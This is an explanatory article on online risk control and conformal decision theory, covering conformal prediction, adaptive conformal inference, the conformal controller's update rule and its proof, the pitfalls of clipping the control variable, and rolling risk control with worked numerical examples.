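# Online risk control and conformal decision theory for sequential decisions

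## What is online risk control, and how does it differ from covering the true answer?

Online risk control is a family of statistical methods for making decisions in sequence, such as a robot's moves or a trading program's orders. The user chooses a target, which is the average loss they will accept. After each decision, a simple rule adjusts one parameter, making the next decision more cautious if the last loss was above the target and bolder if it was below. The average loss can exceed the target only by a margin that shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows. This guarantee requires a cautious setting that keeps losses low, but no assumption about how the data arise. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule directly to decisions and gave that approach its name. The word "conformal" comes from conformal prediction, an older body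 of statistics about sets of possible answers.

### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set is a range or list of answers that a model gives instead of a single guess. Coverage is the share of cases where the set contains the true outcome. A user who tolerates a miss rate α of 10% wants 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction is the most common way to get this from an existing model.

Suppose a forecaster has a temperature model and 19 days of records that were not used to fit it. She computes the model's absolute error on each day and, for 90% coverage, takes the 18th smallest. If that error is 3.1 degrees, she adds a margin of 3.1 degrees on either side of the new forecast, so 20 °C becomes a range from 16.9 to 23.1 °C. The rank comes from the formula ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration days, 1−α is the target coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it gives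 20 × 0.9 = 18. The formula uses n+1 because it counts the new day as well as the calibration days. If nothing sets the new day apart from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20. With only eight calibration days, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there are only eight errors to choose from, so the range has to be infinite.

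"Nothing sets that day apart" is an informal way of saying that the data are exchangeable, meaning they have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite collection, such as cards from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives both as standard cases.

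The guarantee holds for bad models as well as good ones, but their sets will differ greatly in how useful they are. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that if the scores behind the sets are random noise, the sets reach their coverage by being very large. The 90% is also an average over easy and hard cases. The simplest method for image classification tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones more often than it needs to.

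### From misses to losses

A prediction set either contains the true answer or misses it, but many errors vary in size. For example, software that outlines polyps in medical images may leave out 2% of a polyp or half of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extended split conformal prediction to losses that measure the size of an error. This is a batch method, which sets the parameter once from a fixed collection of past cases and then applies it to a new case.

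Let λ be a number that sets how aggressive a decision is, with larger values more aggressive. In the polyp example an aggressive setting marks fewer pixels. Let ℓ_i(λ) be the loss, between 0 and 1, that setting λ would have caused on calibration case i, and suppose this loss never falls as λ rises. For a target risk level ε, choose the largest λ that satisfies

(1/n) Σ ℓ_i(λ) ≤ ε − (1 − ε)/n.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) treats the correction on the right as a budget. The n+1 cases, including the new one, may lose (n+1)ε in total. The new case's loss is unknown, so the rule reserves the worst possible value, 1, for it, and the calibration cases may use the rest. With 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, the budget is 10, so 9 remains for the calibration cases, or about 0.091 each on average. In the temperature example, the budget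 is 20 × 0.1 = 2, which leaves room for one miss in 19 days, and the 18th smallest error is the tightest margin that misses only once. Split conformal prediction is therefore the special case of this rule in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

The proof compares the chosen λ with λ*, the largest setting at which the average loss over all n+1 cases, including the new one, is at most ε. We can't compute λ* in practice because we haven't seen the new case's losses. But the cases are exchangeable, so the new case's expected loss at λ* is at most ε. The rule that chooses λ assumes the new case has the largest possible loss, so λ is no larger than λ*. Since losses never fall as λ rises, the new case's expected loss at λ is also at most ε.

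Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on polyp images with a target of 0.1, using 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration cases. The share of polyp pixels missed averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average is just under the target, as the theorem requires, but many individual splits exceeded it. The guarantee holds on average over draws of both the calibration data and the new case, so a user with a single calibration set can still miss more than the target share.

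The guarantee assumes that the loss is monotone, rising with λ. Decisions can break this assumption, as when a robot stops abruptly out of caution and people walk into it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which the same rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Later work has loosened the restriction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps: a monotone loss makes the choice of parameter stable when one more case joins the data, and stability then gives risk control. The second step also applies to other stable algorithms. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the risk can exceed the target when the loss is bounded but not monotone.

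The batch method is also harder to use in practice for decisions. Once the true temperature is known, anyone can check whether a wider or narrower range would have contained it. But finding the loss of a path that a robot did not take requires a simulator or suitable records, and Lekeufack and colleagues name this requirement as the main limit on their batch version.

### Data that arrive in a stream

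Nineteen days in July are poor calibration data for a forecast in December. Streams of data often fail to be exchangeable in this way. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, mention markets that react to new laws or world events, and models that people deploy in surroundings where nobody had tried them. Their remedy, adaptive conformal inference, is one line long:

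α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is still the miss rate the user wants, and α_t is the miss rate that the method puts into the conformal recipe at step t. err_t is 1 if the set at step t missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these values, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider, and each set that contains the truth raises α_t by 0.0005. It takes nine such sets to offset one miss, so α_t stays level only if about one set in ten misses.

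Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years. With a fixed α, coverage on four stocks strayed far from 90%, and for Fannie Mae this happened during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. Gibbs and Candès chose these four stocks from twelve because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, so the four results don't show how often it fails. The adaptive method did well on all twelve.

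By their theorem, the realized miss rate after T steps is within (max{α_1, 1−α_1} + γ)/(γT) of α, whatever the data. At the settings above, with α_1 = 0.1, this margin is 181/T. It is about 0.018 after 10,000 steps, which is useful. After 500 steps it is 0.36, so the theorem alone guarantees only that the miss rate over the first two years is at most 46%. The theorem therefore does not explain the good coverage in two-year windows, which is an experimental result.

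### What a bound can promise when the data may be anything

In the arbitrary-sequence setting, also called the adversarial setting, theorems hold for any sequence of data. At each step t, the decision-maker sees information x_t, such as a camera image with a model's predictions, and uses the current parameter λ_t to choose a decision. The decision-maker then observes the outcome y_t and the realized loss ℓ_t. The sequence need not come from a probability distribution, and an opponent who wanted the method to fail could choose every x_t and y_t.

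No method can promise a low loss at a particular step under these terms. What remains possible is a long-run risk bound, a bound on the average of the losses that in fact occurred:

(1/T) Σ ℓ_t ≤ ε + C/T,

where C is a constant that does not grow with T. Multiplied through by T, the bound caps the total loss at εT + C. The run as a whole may overspend its budget by a fixed amount, however long it lasts. (Lekeufack and colleagues define a slightly looser version, in which the overspend may grow, so long as it grows more slowly than T.)

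Online risk control bounds the average loss over a run, whereas the batch guarantee bounds the expected loss on the next case. With ε = 0.05, a run of 1,000 steps may contain fifty losses of the maximum size, even all in a row. The two guarantees can differ widely even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in their textbook using quantile tracking, a close relative of adaptive conformal inference that moves the threshold of the set directly. They state that with a fixed step size on such data, the probability that the next set covers the truth never stops returning to nearly 0 and to nearly 1. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate fixes this if the underlying model stabilizes, though smaller steps also make the threshold adapt more slowly to change.

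*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended the update from misses to general losses on a stream, such as the share of pixels in an image whose true depth falls outside the predicted range. Its method still controlled the risk of a prediction set, which conformal decision theory does not use.

### The pedestrian on the far side of the square

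A robot crossing a crowded square shows why one might drop the coverage requirement. A planner built on prediction sets forecasts where each person will walk, draws a region around each forecast, and looks for a path that avoids all the regions. Suppose someone on the far side of the square turns unexpectedly and leaves her region. That counts as a miss, so α_t falls and every region grows, including those around people next to the robot, whose movements the model had forecast well. In a simulation on pedestrian tracks from the Stanford Drone Dataset, Lekeufack and colleagues found that this frequently left the robot with no way forward, even though the person who turned had never been near its path.

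The mismatch can also be dangerous, because 90% coverage allows one miss in ten, and those misses could involve the pedestrian directly in front of the robot.

If the loss depends instead on how close the robot came to the nearest person, the distant pedestrian's turn does not change the loss, and so it does not change the parameter. The robot responds to errors in prediction only insofar as they affect what it does. (In the simulation it also reached its goal sooner than the set-based planner.)

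Coverage still has two advantages. Any planner can use a prediction set, including one not yet built, whereas someone has to specify a decision loss, which ties the calibration to one use. Coverage also has a guaranteed fallback, since a set that contains every possible answer never misses. Decisions have no such guarantee. A vehicle at speed may have no action that is safe within the next second, and Lekeufack and colleagues accept that domain experts must judge whether a safe decision exists. Their theorem assumes that one does and allows it several steps to take effect.

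### Notation, and a trap in the literature

From here on, ℓ_t is the realized loss at step t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1; ε is the target risk level; λ_t is the control variable; and η is the step size. A larger λ always means a more aggressive decision. In these symbols the online rule is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

which has the same form as adaptive conformal inference, with a general loss in place of the miss. Published work does not agree on the direction, and the paper that introduced conformal decision theory is not consistent with itself.

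| Work | Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and Candès | α_t | smaller sets, more aggressive |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control* | λ | larger sets, more cautious |
| Feldman and colleagues | θ_t | larger sets, more cautious |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, textbook, quantile tracking | q_t | larger sets, more cautious |
| Lekeufack and colleagues | λ_t | more aggressive in the theorem, more cautious in the robot experiment |

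Recent papers still use different conventions. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), on controllers built from requirements in ordinary language, orders its decisions by a parameter k that increases with caution, while *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses λ for the step size. In an online update, the bracketed term determines the parameter's direction. If the term is target minus loss, a larger parameter means bolder decisions, and if it is loss minus target, a larger parameter means more cautious ones.

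## How does a conformal controller hold the average loss near its target?

A conformal controller updates its control variable λ by λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t). Each update changes λ in proportion to the gap between the target ε and the loss ℓ_t, so the total drop in λ since the start is proportional to the total excess loss so far. If some cautious setting reliably keeps losses low, λ can fall only a limited distance, and the total excess stays below a fixed amount however long the run lasts.

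### The parts of a controller

Lekeufack and colleagues start from a family of decision functions D_t^λ, one for each value of λ, that map the information x_t to an action u_t. The family can change from step to step, for instance because a robot's available paths depend on its position. Earlier losses have already determined λ_t when x_t arrives. The controller takes the action u_t = D_t^{λ_t}(x_t), then computes λ_{t+1} once it knows the realized loss.

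The designer chooses what λ controls. In a factory simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, λ is the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picks up items. In their trading simulation, λ sets the width of an interval around the forecast return, and the program trades only when the whole interval lies on one side of zero. A larger λ narrows the interval, which produces more trades. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) used λ to loosen or tighten a constraint that keeps a robot away from pedestrians.

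Lekeufack and colleagues suggest a rule that uses a single number, λ_t, to choose from any set of actions. Among the actions whose predicted loss is at most λ_t, the rule picks the one with the highest predicted utility. The predictions can be badly wrong because λ_t adjusts to the realized losses. If the model predicts half the true loss, the realized losses come out too high, λ_t falls, and the rule admits fewer actions. So λ_t = 0.3 is a cutoff on the predicted loss, not a forecast of the actual loss. The rule needs a safe action to switch to when λ_t gets low enough.

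### Summing the update

The first two updates are λ_2 = λ_1 + η(ε − ℓ_1) and λ_3 = λ_2 + η(ε − ℓ_2). Adding up t of these makes all the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

λ_{t+1} = λ_1 + ηtε − η Σ ℓ_s,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. Rearranging for the average loss gives

(1/t) Σ ℓ_s = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1})/(ηt).

This equality holds for any losses, since the derivation uses only the update. If λ is back at its starting value, the average loss so far is exactly ε. If λ has fallen, the total loss exceeds εt by (λ_1 − λ_{t+1})/η. If λ has risen, that expression is negative, and its absolute value is how far the total loss is below εt.

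Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, point out that the same cancellation happens in gradient descent, the standard method of improving a parameter θ by small steps against the slope of a loss function. With a constant step size η, the average slope over T steps equals (θ_1 − θ_{T+1})/(ηT). This average goes to zero exactly when θ grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the loss functions need not be convex (bowl-shaped). In a conformal controller, ℓ_t − ε takes the place of the slope. The two methods share only the algebra, because for most decision rules there is no explicit function whose slope is ℓ_t − ε.

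Angelopoulos and colleagues also distinguish this kind of result from regret, the usual measure for algorithms that learn from a stream. Regret is the total loss minus the total that the best fixed parameter, chosen in hindsight, would have incurred. For the loss |θ|, the slope is +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. A parameter that alternates between +1 and −1 has an average slope near zero, yet its loss is 1 at every step, while θ = 0 would have had no loss. A parameter that approaches zero from the right has vanishing average regret, but its average slope is always 1. Neither property implies the other, so a conformal controller can keep its average loss at the target while λ_t is far from the most useful setting.

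### How far λ can fall

The identity alone does not keep the average loss near its target. If every decision loses 1, λ drops by η(1 − ε) at every step, and the identity correctly gives an average loss of 1. The controller also needs something to stop λ from falling indefinitely.

Lekeufack and colleagues call the missing condition eventual safety. A family of decisions is eventually safe if, for some value λ_safe, loss level ε_safe and number of steps K, the average loss is at most ε_safe over any K successive steps in which λ stays at or below λ_safe. The decision taken at or below λ_safe is the fallback decision. The theorem also requires ε_safe ≤ ε, so users can't set a target below the average loss their fallback achieves.

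For K = 1, this keeps λ from going below λ_safe − η, provided it starts at or above that value. When λ is at or below λ_safe, the loss is at most ε, so the update cannot lower λ. When λ is above λ_safe, one update can lower it by at most η, because ε and ℓ_t both lie between 0 and 1.

For general K the claim is that λ_t ≥ λ_safe − Kη at every step, provided λ_1 ≥ λ_safe − η. The proof is by contradiction:

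1. Suppose λ does go below λ_safe − Kη, and let t be the first step at which this happens.
2. Since λ moves by at most η per step, it was below λ_safe − (K−1)η one step earlier, below λ_safe − (K−2)η two steps earlier, and below λ_safe K steps earlier. (The condition on λ_1 guarantees that K earlier steps exist.)
3. So λ was below λ_safe at each of the K steps before t. By eventual safety, the average loss over those steps was at most ε_safe, and hence at most ε.
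4. Adding up the K updates gives λ_t = λ_{t−K} + Kη(ε − average loss over those steps), so λ_t ≥ λ_{t−K}.
5. But t was the first step below λ_safe − Kη, so λ_{t−K} was at or above that line. Then λ_t is too, which contradicts step 1.

Putting λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_safe − Kη into the identity gives the theorem. For every t from K onward,

(1/t) Σ ℓ_s ≤ ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The bracket is the most by which the total loss can exceed its target. The first part is the distance from λ's starting value down to its safe value, measured in steps of size η. The second part allows for the K steps that the fallback may need to take effect. Lekeufack and colleagues show that the average excess still shrinks like 1/t if λ starts lower than the theorem permits.

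The proof depends on λ being a single number. Angelopoulos and colleagues study gradient descent whose updates never point outward once the parameter is far enough from the origin, which is close to what eventual safety provides with K = 1. A single parameter stays bounded, and the average gradient shrinks like 1/T. With two or more parameters, every update can be at right angles to the direction of the origin, so the parameters spiral outward and their distance from the origin grows like √T. The average gradient then shrinks only like 1/√T, unless the pull toward the origin is strong enough.

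### A gap between the definition and the proof

Step 3 of the proof applies eventual safety to the K steps before t, wherever t happens to fall. Lekeufack and colleagues wrote their definition for steps 1 to K only. Consider a robot whose brakes work at first and fail for good at step 500. It satisfies the written definition with K = 1, but from step 500 on it may lose 1 at every step, and its average loss then tends to 1. The theorem needs the condition to hold for every window of K successive steps, which is how the term is used here. (If the family of decisions never changes, the two versions agree, because the definition already covers every possible sequence of inputs and outcomes.)

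Lekeufack and colleagues allow K > 1 because a planner may be unable to change a robot's path within one step. But that last clause covers "every possible sequence", including one in which the robot is moving at full speed toward a person at each of the K steps, even though it has been braking throughout. If the family of decisions is fixed, the worst input can recur K times, so a low average over K steps is no easier to guarantee than a low loss at each step. A larger K helps only if the condition is limited to sequences that the robot's physics allows, or if the family D_t reflects the robot's current speed. The proof holds under either reading, and the second fits the paper's description of D_t as the set of paths the robot can physically follow at time t.

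### A worked example

Let ε = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ_1 = 1, λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. A loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A step without loss raises it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it takes 19 such steps to undo one full loss. Here are six steps, with a partial loss at the third:

| Step t | λ_t | Loss ℓ_t | λ_{t+1} | Overspend (total loss − 0.05t) | Average loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.005 | −0.05 | 0 |
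| 2 | 1.005 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.90 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.4 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 0.467 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.880 | 1.20 | 0.350 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 1 | 0.785 | 2.15 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 0.785 | 0 | 0.790 | 2.10 | 0.400 |

In every row, λ_{t+1} equals 1 minus a tenth of the overspend. After six steps the identity gives an average loss of 0.05 + (1 − 0.790)/(0.1 × 6) = 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, which matches the last column. This average is eight times the target but is still consistent with the theorem. The constant in the bound is 1/0.1 + 1 = 11, so the bound after six steps is 0.05 + 11/6, or about 1.88, and no average loss can exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at step 12.

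To see how much of the allowance an opponent can use, suppose that every decision with λ above 0 loses 1 and that the fallback loses nothing. The first 11 decisions each lose 1, lowering λ to −0.045. Ten fallback steps then raise it to 0.005, just above the safe value, and step 22 loses 1 again. From then on, one step in every 20 loses 1, which is exactly 5%.

| Steps | Upper bound from the theorem | Average loss against this opponent |
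|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.0511 | 0.0510 |

The opponent's excess loss peaks at 10.9, and the theorem's bound is 11, so a better proof could not lower the bound much. To lower it further, the user has to change the settings.

Lowering the starting value λ_1 shrinks the constant in the bound. Theorem 1 of Lekeufack and colleagues allows λ_1 to be as low as λ_safe − η, which is −0.1 here. The constant is then −1 + 1 = 0, so the average loss is at most 0.05 at every step. However, the controller then begins with at least 21 fallback decisions. If these incur no loss, the first full loss can come at step 22 without breaking the bound, because the target allows a total loss of 1.05 over the first 21 steps. A larger η also shrinks the constant, but it makes λ swing more widely from step to step.

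K may need to be much larger than the number of steps with high loss, which loosens the bound. Suppose that a robot needs two steps to brake and loses 1 at each, then nothing. Its average loss over K steps is 2/K, which is 1 at K = 2 and falls to the target of 0.05 only at K = 40. The constant becomes 10 + 40 = 50, and the bound after 1,000 steps rises from 0.061 to 0.10. A lower target requires an even larger K, such as K = 200 for ε = 0.01.

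### What the proof needs, and what it doesn't

The proof makes no assumptions about how the data are generated, including independence, so it holds even if an opponent chooses x_t and y_t after seeing λ_t.

The proof doesn't need a good predictive model either. A planner fed random noise would incur high losses, so the controller would spend most of its time at or near the fallback. The average loss would stay within the bound, though the robot might never cross the square.

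The loss also does not have to rise with λ, although the standard batch method requires this. The proof never compares the losses that two values of λ would have caused at the same step. It only needs the losses to be low at or below λ_safe, and above that they can rise and fall in any pattern. But the controller may then get stuck. Suppose the fallback has no loss, values of λ between 0 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.5, and values above 0.5 have a loss of only 0.02. Starting at λ_1 = 0.4, the controller moves down to the fallback, rises slightly above zero, incurs another loss of 0.5 and drops again. Its average loss settles at the target, as the theorem guarantees, but it never reaches the values above 0.5, where bolder decisions would have been safer.

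Unlike the batch method, the controller needs to know the realized loss only for the action it took. It needs that loss before the next update, but in practice the loss may arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles a fixed delay for prediction intervals by splitting the stream into interleaved subsequences, each with its own parameter, updated in the usual way. A long-run bound still holds, but it is looser because the cumulative loss can exceed its target separately in each subsequence. In the example above, ten subsequences could exceed the target by a total of 110 instead of 11, which would raise the bound on the average loss after 1,000 steps to 0.16.

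The losses also have to be bounded, because the proof relies on λ moving by at most η per step. If a single loss could be as high as 100, one step could lower λ by almost 100η, and the allowance for K = 1 would have to grow accordingly. If the loss had no upper limit, no constant allowance would be large enough.

The fallback is the hardest condition to check. Huriot and Sibai are unusual in deriving a safe value instead of assuming one. They assume that the errors in predicted pedestrian positions and velocities never exceed known or unknown limits, and that the safety constraint responds to those errors at a limited rate. From these limits they calculate how far λ must tighten the constraint to bring the loss down to any chosen level within one step, so that K = 1. Their loss measures the gap between the constraint the robot used and the one it would have used with perfect predictions.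 It doesn't measure collisions, and they state that their method does not guarantee avoiding them.

Huriot and Sibai's derivation also assumes that the robot can always find a motion that satisfies the tightened constraint. In one of their test scenes, this was true only for step sizes of 1 or less. Larger step sizes sometimes made the constraint so strict that no motion satisfied it. This is a limitation because a very low λ is supposed to produce a very safe decision, but here it can leave the robot without one. Huriot and Sibai suggest using the nearest larger λ for which a motion exists, but warn that this might affect the guarantee.

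Some control may still be possible without a fallback, but at a slower rate. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) extends conformal decision theory to the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%. In part of its construction, even the most cautious decision can lose more than the target at some steps. The method handles these steps by controlling how they arise, and its excess shrinks like 1/√T, which after 10,000 steps is a hundred times as large as 1/T.

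### Clipping the control variable

Many parameters have a natural range. A conveyor belt can't run at a negative speed, and Lekeufack and colleagues take λ between 0 and 1 in their factory simulation, although in their theorem λ can be any real number. The obvious way to keep λ in its range is to clip it, moving it back to the nearest end whenever an update takes it outside. Clipping changes the identity, since λ no longer reflects every loss in full.

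Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, worked out the exact correction for prediction sets. For a conformal controller, let a_s be the amount by which clipping at the bottom of the range raised λ at step s, and let b_s be the amount by which clipping at the top lowered it. Then

(1/t) Σ ℓ_s = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1})/(ηt) + (1/(ηt)) Σ (a_s − b_s).

Clipping at the top makes the last term smaller, which never weakens an upper bound, but clipping at the bottom makes it larger, because it erases part of the accumulated excess loss that the controller would otherwise have had to offset with cautious decisions. Lai and Raskutti conclude that the long-run upper bound still holds if the total of the a_s grows more slowly than t. For the average to converge to the target from both sides, the b_s must be negligible as well.

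Clipping λ from below can do severe damage even with a perfect fallback. Suppose λ in the example above is clipped at 0, the safe value. At λ = 0 the fallback loses nothing, and λ rises to 0.005. The opponent then causes a loss of 1, which would take λ to −0.09, but clipping returns it to 0. This cycle repeats, so the controller loses 1 at every second step and its average loss is 0.50, against a target of 0.05. Without clipping, λ would have stayed at −0.09 after the loss, and the controller would have used the fallback for 19 steps before λ rose above 0 again.

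*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) constructs a similar failure for a rule that repeatedly chooses among several options. One option has a long record of success and then stops working. Each failure should push the control variable toward caution, but the variable soon reaches its limit and stops moving. Because the option's earlier record is so long, its overall success rate stays high enough that the rule keeps choosing it throughout the outage. Lengthening that record can make the outage arbitrarily long.

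This mistake is also easy to make in a proof. In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) withdrew a long-run coverage theorem from their earlier preprint because the theorem was false for the clipped update they had used in the experiments.

There are two safe ways to respect a range. The first is to clip the action but not λ. The belt stops whenever λ_t is at or below 0 and runs at full speed whenever λ_t is at or above 1, while λ_t keeps moving outside the range. The original identity then holds exactly, and a stopped belt is a fallback because it causes no failed grasps. The work on conditional value-at-risk uses this method, deliberately leaving λ unclipped and extending the loss function beyond the natural range. The second is to set the lower limit at or below λ_safe − Kη, which is −0.1 in the example. If the fallback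 works, λ never falls below that value and the limit never takes effect. The fallback assumption must therefore be false if λ does fall below it, so raising an alarm there is more useful than clipping.

An upper limit on λ, however, is often worth having. Suppose that the example controller goes through 2,000 steps without any loss. Without a cap, λ rises from 1 to 11, and the total loss is 100 below what the target allows. If conditions then turn bad, the controller can incur a loss of 1 at each of the next 116 steps before it reaches the fallback. The average over the whole run stays close to the target, but that does not protect anyone who meets the robot during those 116 steps. With λ capped at 1, the controller would reach the fallback after 11 such steps. The cap also strengthens the guarantee. Because λ is never more than 1 at the start of any window, the total loss over any n successive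 steps is at most 0.05n + 11. The drawback is that the controller gives up some of the loss allowance it built up in quiet periods, so its average loss may stay below the target.

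## How is the same rule applied to prediction sets with losses other than miscoverage?

The most cautious prediction set is the full set, which contains every possible outcome, and the most aggressive is the empty set, so both extremes are known in advance. Feldman and colleagues used this to build rolling risk control, which applies the conformal controller's update to prediction sets and keeps the average loss from straying far above or below its target.

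### Rolling risk control

Adaptive conformal inference, the rule for misses, adjusts a miss rate and then looks up the matching quantile of past errors. The look-up only makes sense for a loss of 0 or 1. Rolling risk control drops it and lets the control variable set the size of the set directly. Here λ_t is the negative of the original parameter, so a larger λ_t still means a smaller, more aggressive set. Each step has five parts:

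1. Build a prediction set from the input x_t, using the current model and λ_t.
2. Observe the outcome y_t.
3. Compute the loss ℓ_t of the set.
4. Update λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).
5. Retrain the model on the new pair (x_t, y_t).

Retraining comes last so that the loss always measures a model that has not yet been trained on y_t. Memorizing the training data therefore does not lower this loss.

When the target is a single number, such as an electricity price, the model estimates a lower and an upper limit, and the method moves both outward by −λ_t. At λ_t = −2, the range extends two units further on each side. Positive values make the range narrower than the model's own, and if λ_t is large enough, the limits cross and the set is empty.

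The guarantee has two conditions besides a bounded loss. Below some value a of the control variable, the set must be full, with a loss under ε. Above some value b, it must be empty, with a loss over ε. The condition at a is eventual safety with K = 1, where the full set is the fallback. The condition at b stops λ from rising forever, since an empty set loses more than the target and so lowers λ. If λ starts between a and b, it stays between a − η and b + η, and the summation identity gives

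|(1/T) Σ ℓ_t − ε| ≤ ((b − a)/η + 1)/T.

A controller for decisions has only the upper half of this bound, because there may be no decision that is sure to lose more than the target. For example, a robot in an empty square hits nobody at any speed, so λ keeps rising and the average loss stays below ε, which needs no correction. With prediction sets, the lower half is useful because it rules out sets that meet the target by being needlessly large. But if a model's ranges never miss, the method also shrinks them until they miss at the target rate, even if that means returning empty sets.

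The bound can also be too loose to explain good results. In their regression experiments, Feldman and colleagues set a and b to −9,999 and 9,999, as safeguards they didn't expect λ to reach. Even with the largest step size they tried, 0.35, and λ starting at 0, the bound allows the total loss to differ from its target by about 28,600 in a run of 15,000 steps. Measured coverage was still 90%, so, by the identity, λ ended far inside its limits.

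The conditions concern only the two extremes, so the designer can choose how the set changes between them. Feldman and colleagues use this to speed up the response without changing the step size, which has to stay fixed. One option makes the margin grow exponentially with −λ, by 1.7 units as −λ goes from 0 to 1 and by 34.5 as −λ goes from 3 to 4. Another adds an offset that depends on how far the last outcome fell outside its range. On five real data series, including wind power and road traffic, the version with the offset reached the same 90% coverage as the plain version, with narrower ranges and shorter runs of misses.

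### Losses that measure how much a set leaves out

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle, a car and a bench, and the prediction set contains all of these labels except the bench. The false negative proportion is the share of true labels that the set leaves out, which is 0.25 here. Wrong labels in the set don't increase it. The full set has a loss of 0 and the empty set has a loss of 1, so the conditions hold for any target between 0 and 1.

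In depth estimation, the model predicts the distance at each pixel of a camera image, and the method puts a range around each prediction. The loss is the share of pixels whose true depth lies outside their range. One control variable stretches all the ranges in an image, but their widths can differ. Feldman and colleagues based the width of each pixel's range on the errors at that pixel in the previous five frames, after shifting those frames to follow moving objects.

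They tested this on road scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. They trained the depth model on the first 6,000 frames, ran the method on the later frames, and measured its performance on frames 8,001 to 10,000. The model also received the true depth at 200 random pixels per frame, which it needed to set the scale of its estimates. With a target loss of 20%, average coverage was 80.00%. The ranges were 18 metres wide on average, which would be of limited help in determining whether a car should brake.

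### Counting misses in a row

Three misses in fifteen predictions give 80% coverage whether they are scattered or consecutive, but three in a row may be much worse for the user. Feldman and colleagues therefore define a miss counter, which rises by 1 at every miss and returns to 0 whenever the set contains the truth. Three scattered misses give an average count of 3/15 = 0.2. Three consecutive misses bring the counter to 1, 2 and then 3, so the average is 6/15 = 0.4.

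The counter is 0 when the set covers the truth and at least 1 when it misses. Its average is therefore at least the miss rate, so any upper limit on the average also limits the miss rate.

Feldman and colleagues choose a target by considering an ideal model that misses independently 10% of the time. Its counter is at least 1 with probability 0.1, at least 2 with probability 0.01, and so on, and these probabilities sum to the counter's average, 1/9. Controlling the counter at 1/9 guarantees only 88.9% coverage, because the miss rate could reach 1/9 if every miss were isolated. With this target, a first miss lowers λ by 0.89η and a third consecutive miss lowers it by 2.89η, so the sets widen faster as a run of misses continues.

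The loss now depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. The proof allows this but requires a bounded loss, and the count of consecutive misses has no upper limit. Feldman and colleagues suggest capping the count at a large number, although they left it uncapped in their experiments because it never got very high. On the five data series, controlling coverage alone left the average count above 1/9, which suggests that misses came in clusters. Controlling the count brought its average down to the target and also gave valid coverage.

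### Several targets at once

Misses can also cluster within an image. Each frame in the depth experiment has 448 × 448 pixels. Feldman and colleagues define the centre as the middle 50 × 50, or about 1.2% of the image. The ranges could miss the whole centre, where the car ahead is likely to be, and add only 0.012 to the loss. When only the pixel loss was controlled, coverage of the centre fell below 60% on 17% of steps.

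The remedy is to add a second loss with a target of 10%. This loss is 1 if the ranges cover at most 60% of the centre and 0 otherwise. Each loss has its own control variable, updated by the usual rule with its own target and step size. The variable that gives the wider ranges then determines the prediction set.

With both losses controlled, the centre failed on 9.9% of steps. Image coverage rose to about 85.6%, above the 80% target, because limiting failures at the centre required wider ranges.

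The theory allows for this overshoot. If either variable falls far enough, the set is full, both losses are below their targets, and that variable rises again. Each variable therefore has a lower limit, which gives each loss its own upper bound of ε plus a constant divided by T. The lower limits also prevent the variables from spiralling outward together, as the parameters of gradient descent can. But one variable can rise indefinitely while the other, more conservative one determines the set, so the first variable's average loss can stay below its target. Feldman and colleagues prove exact control of all the losses only under a stronger condition, that the set is also empty whenever any variable gets too high. This requires that one variable is never low enough to make the set full while another is high enough to make it empty, which may not hold when the losses measure different things.

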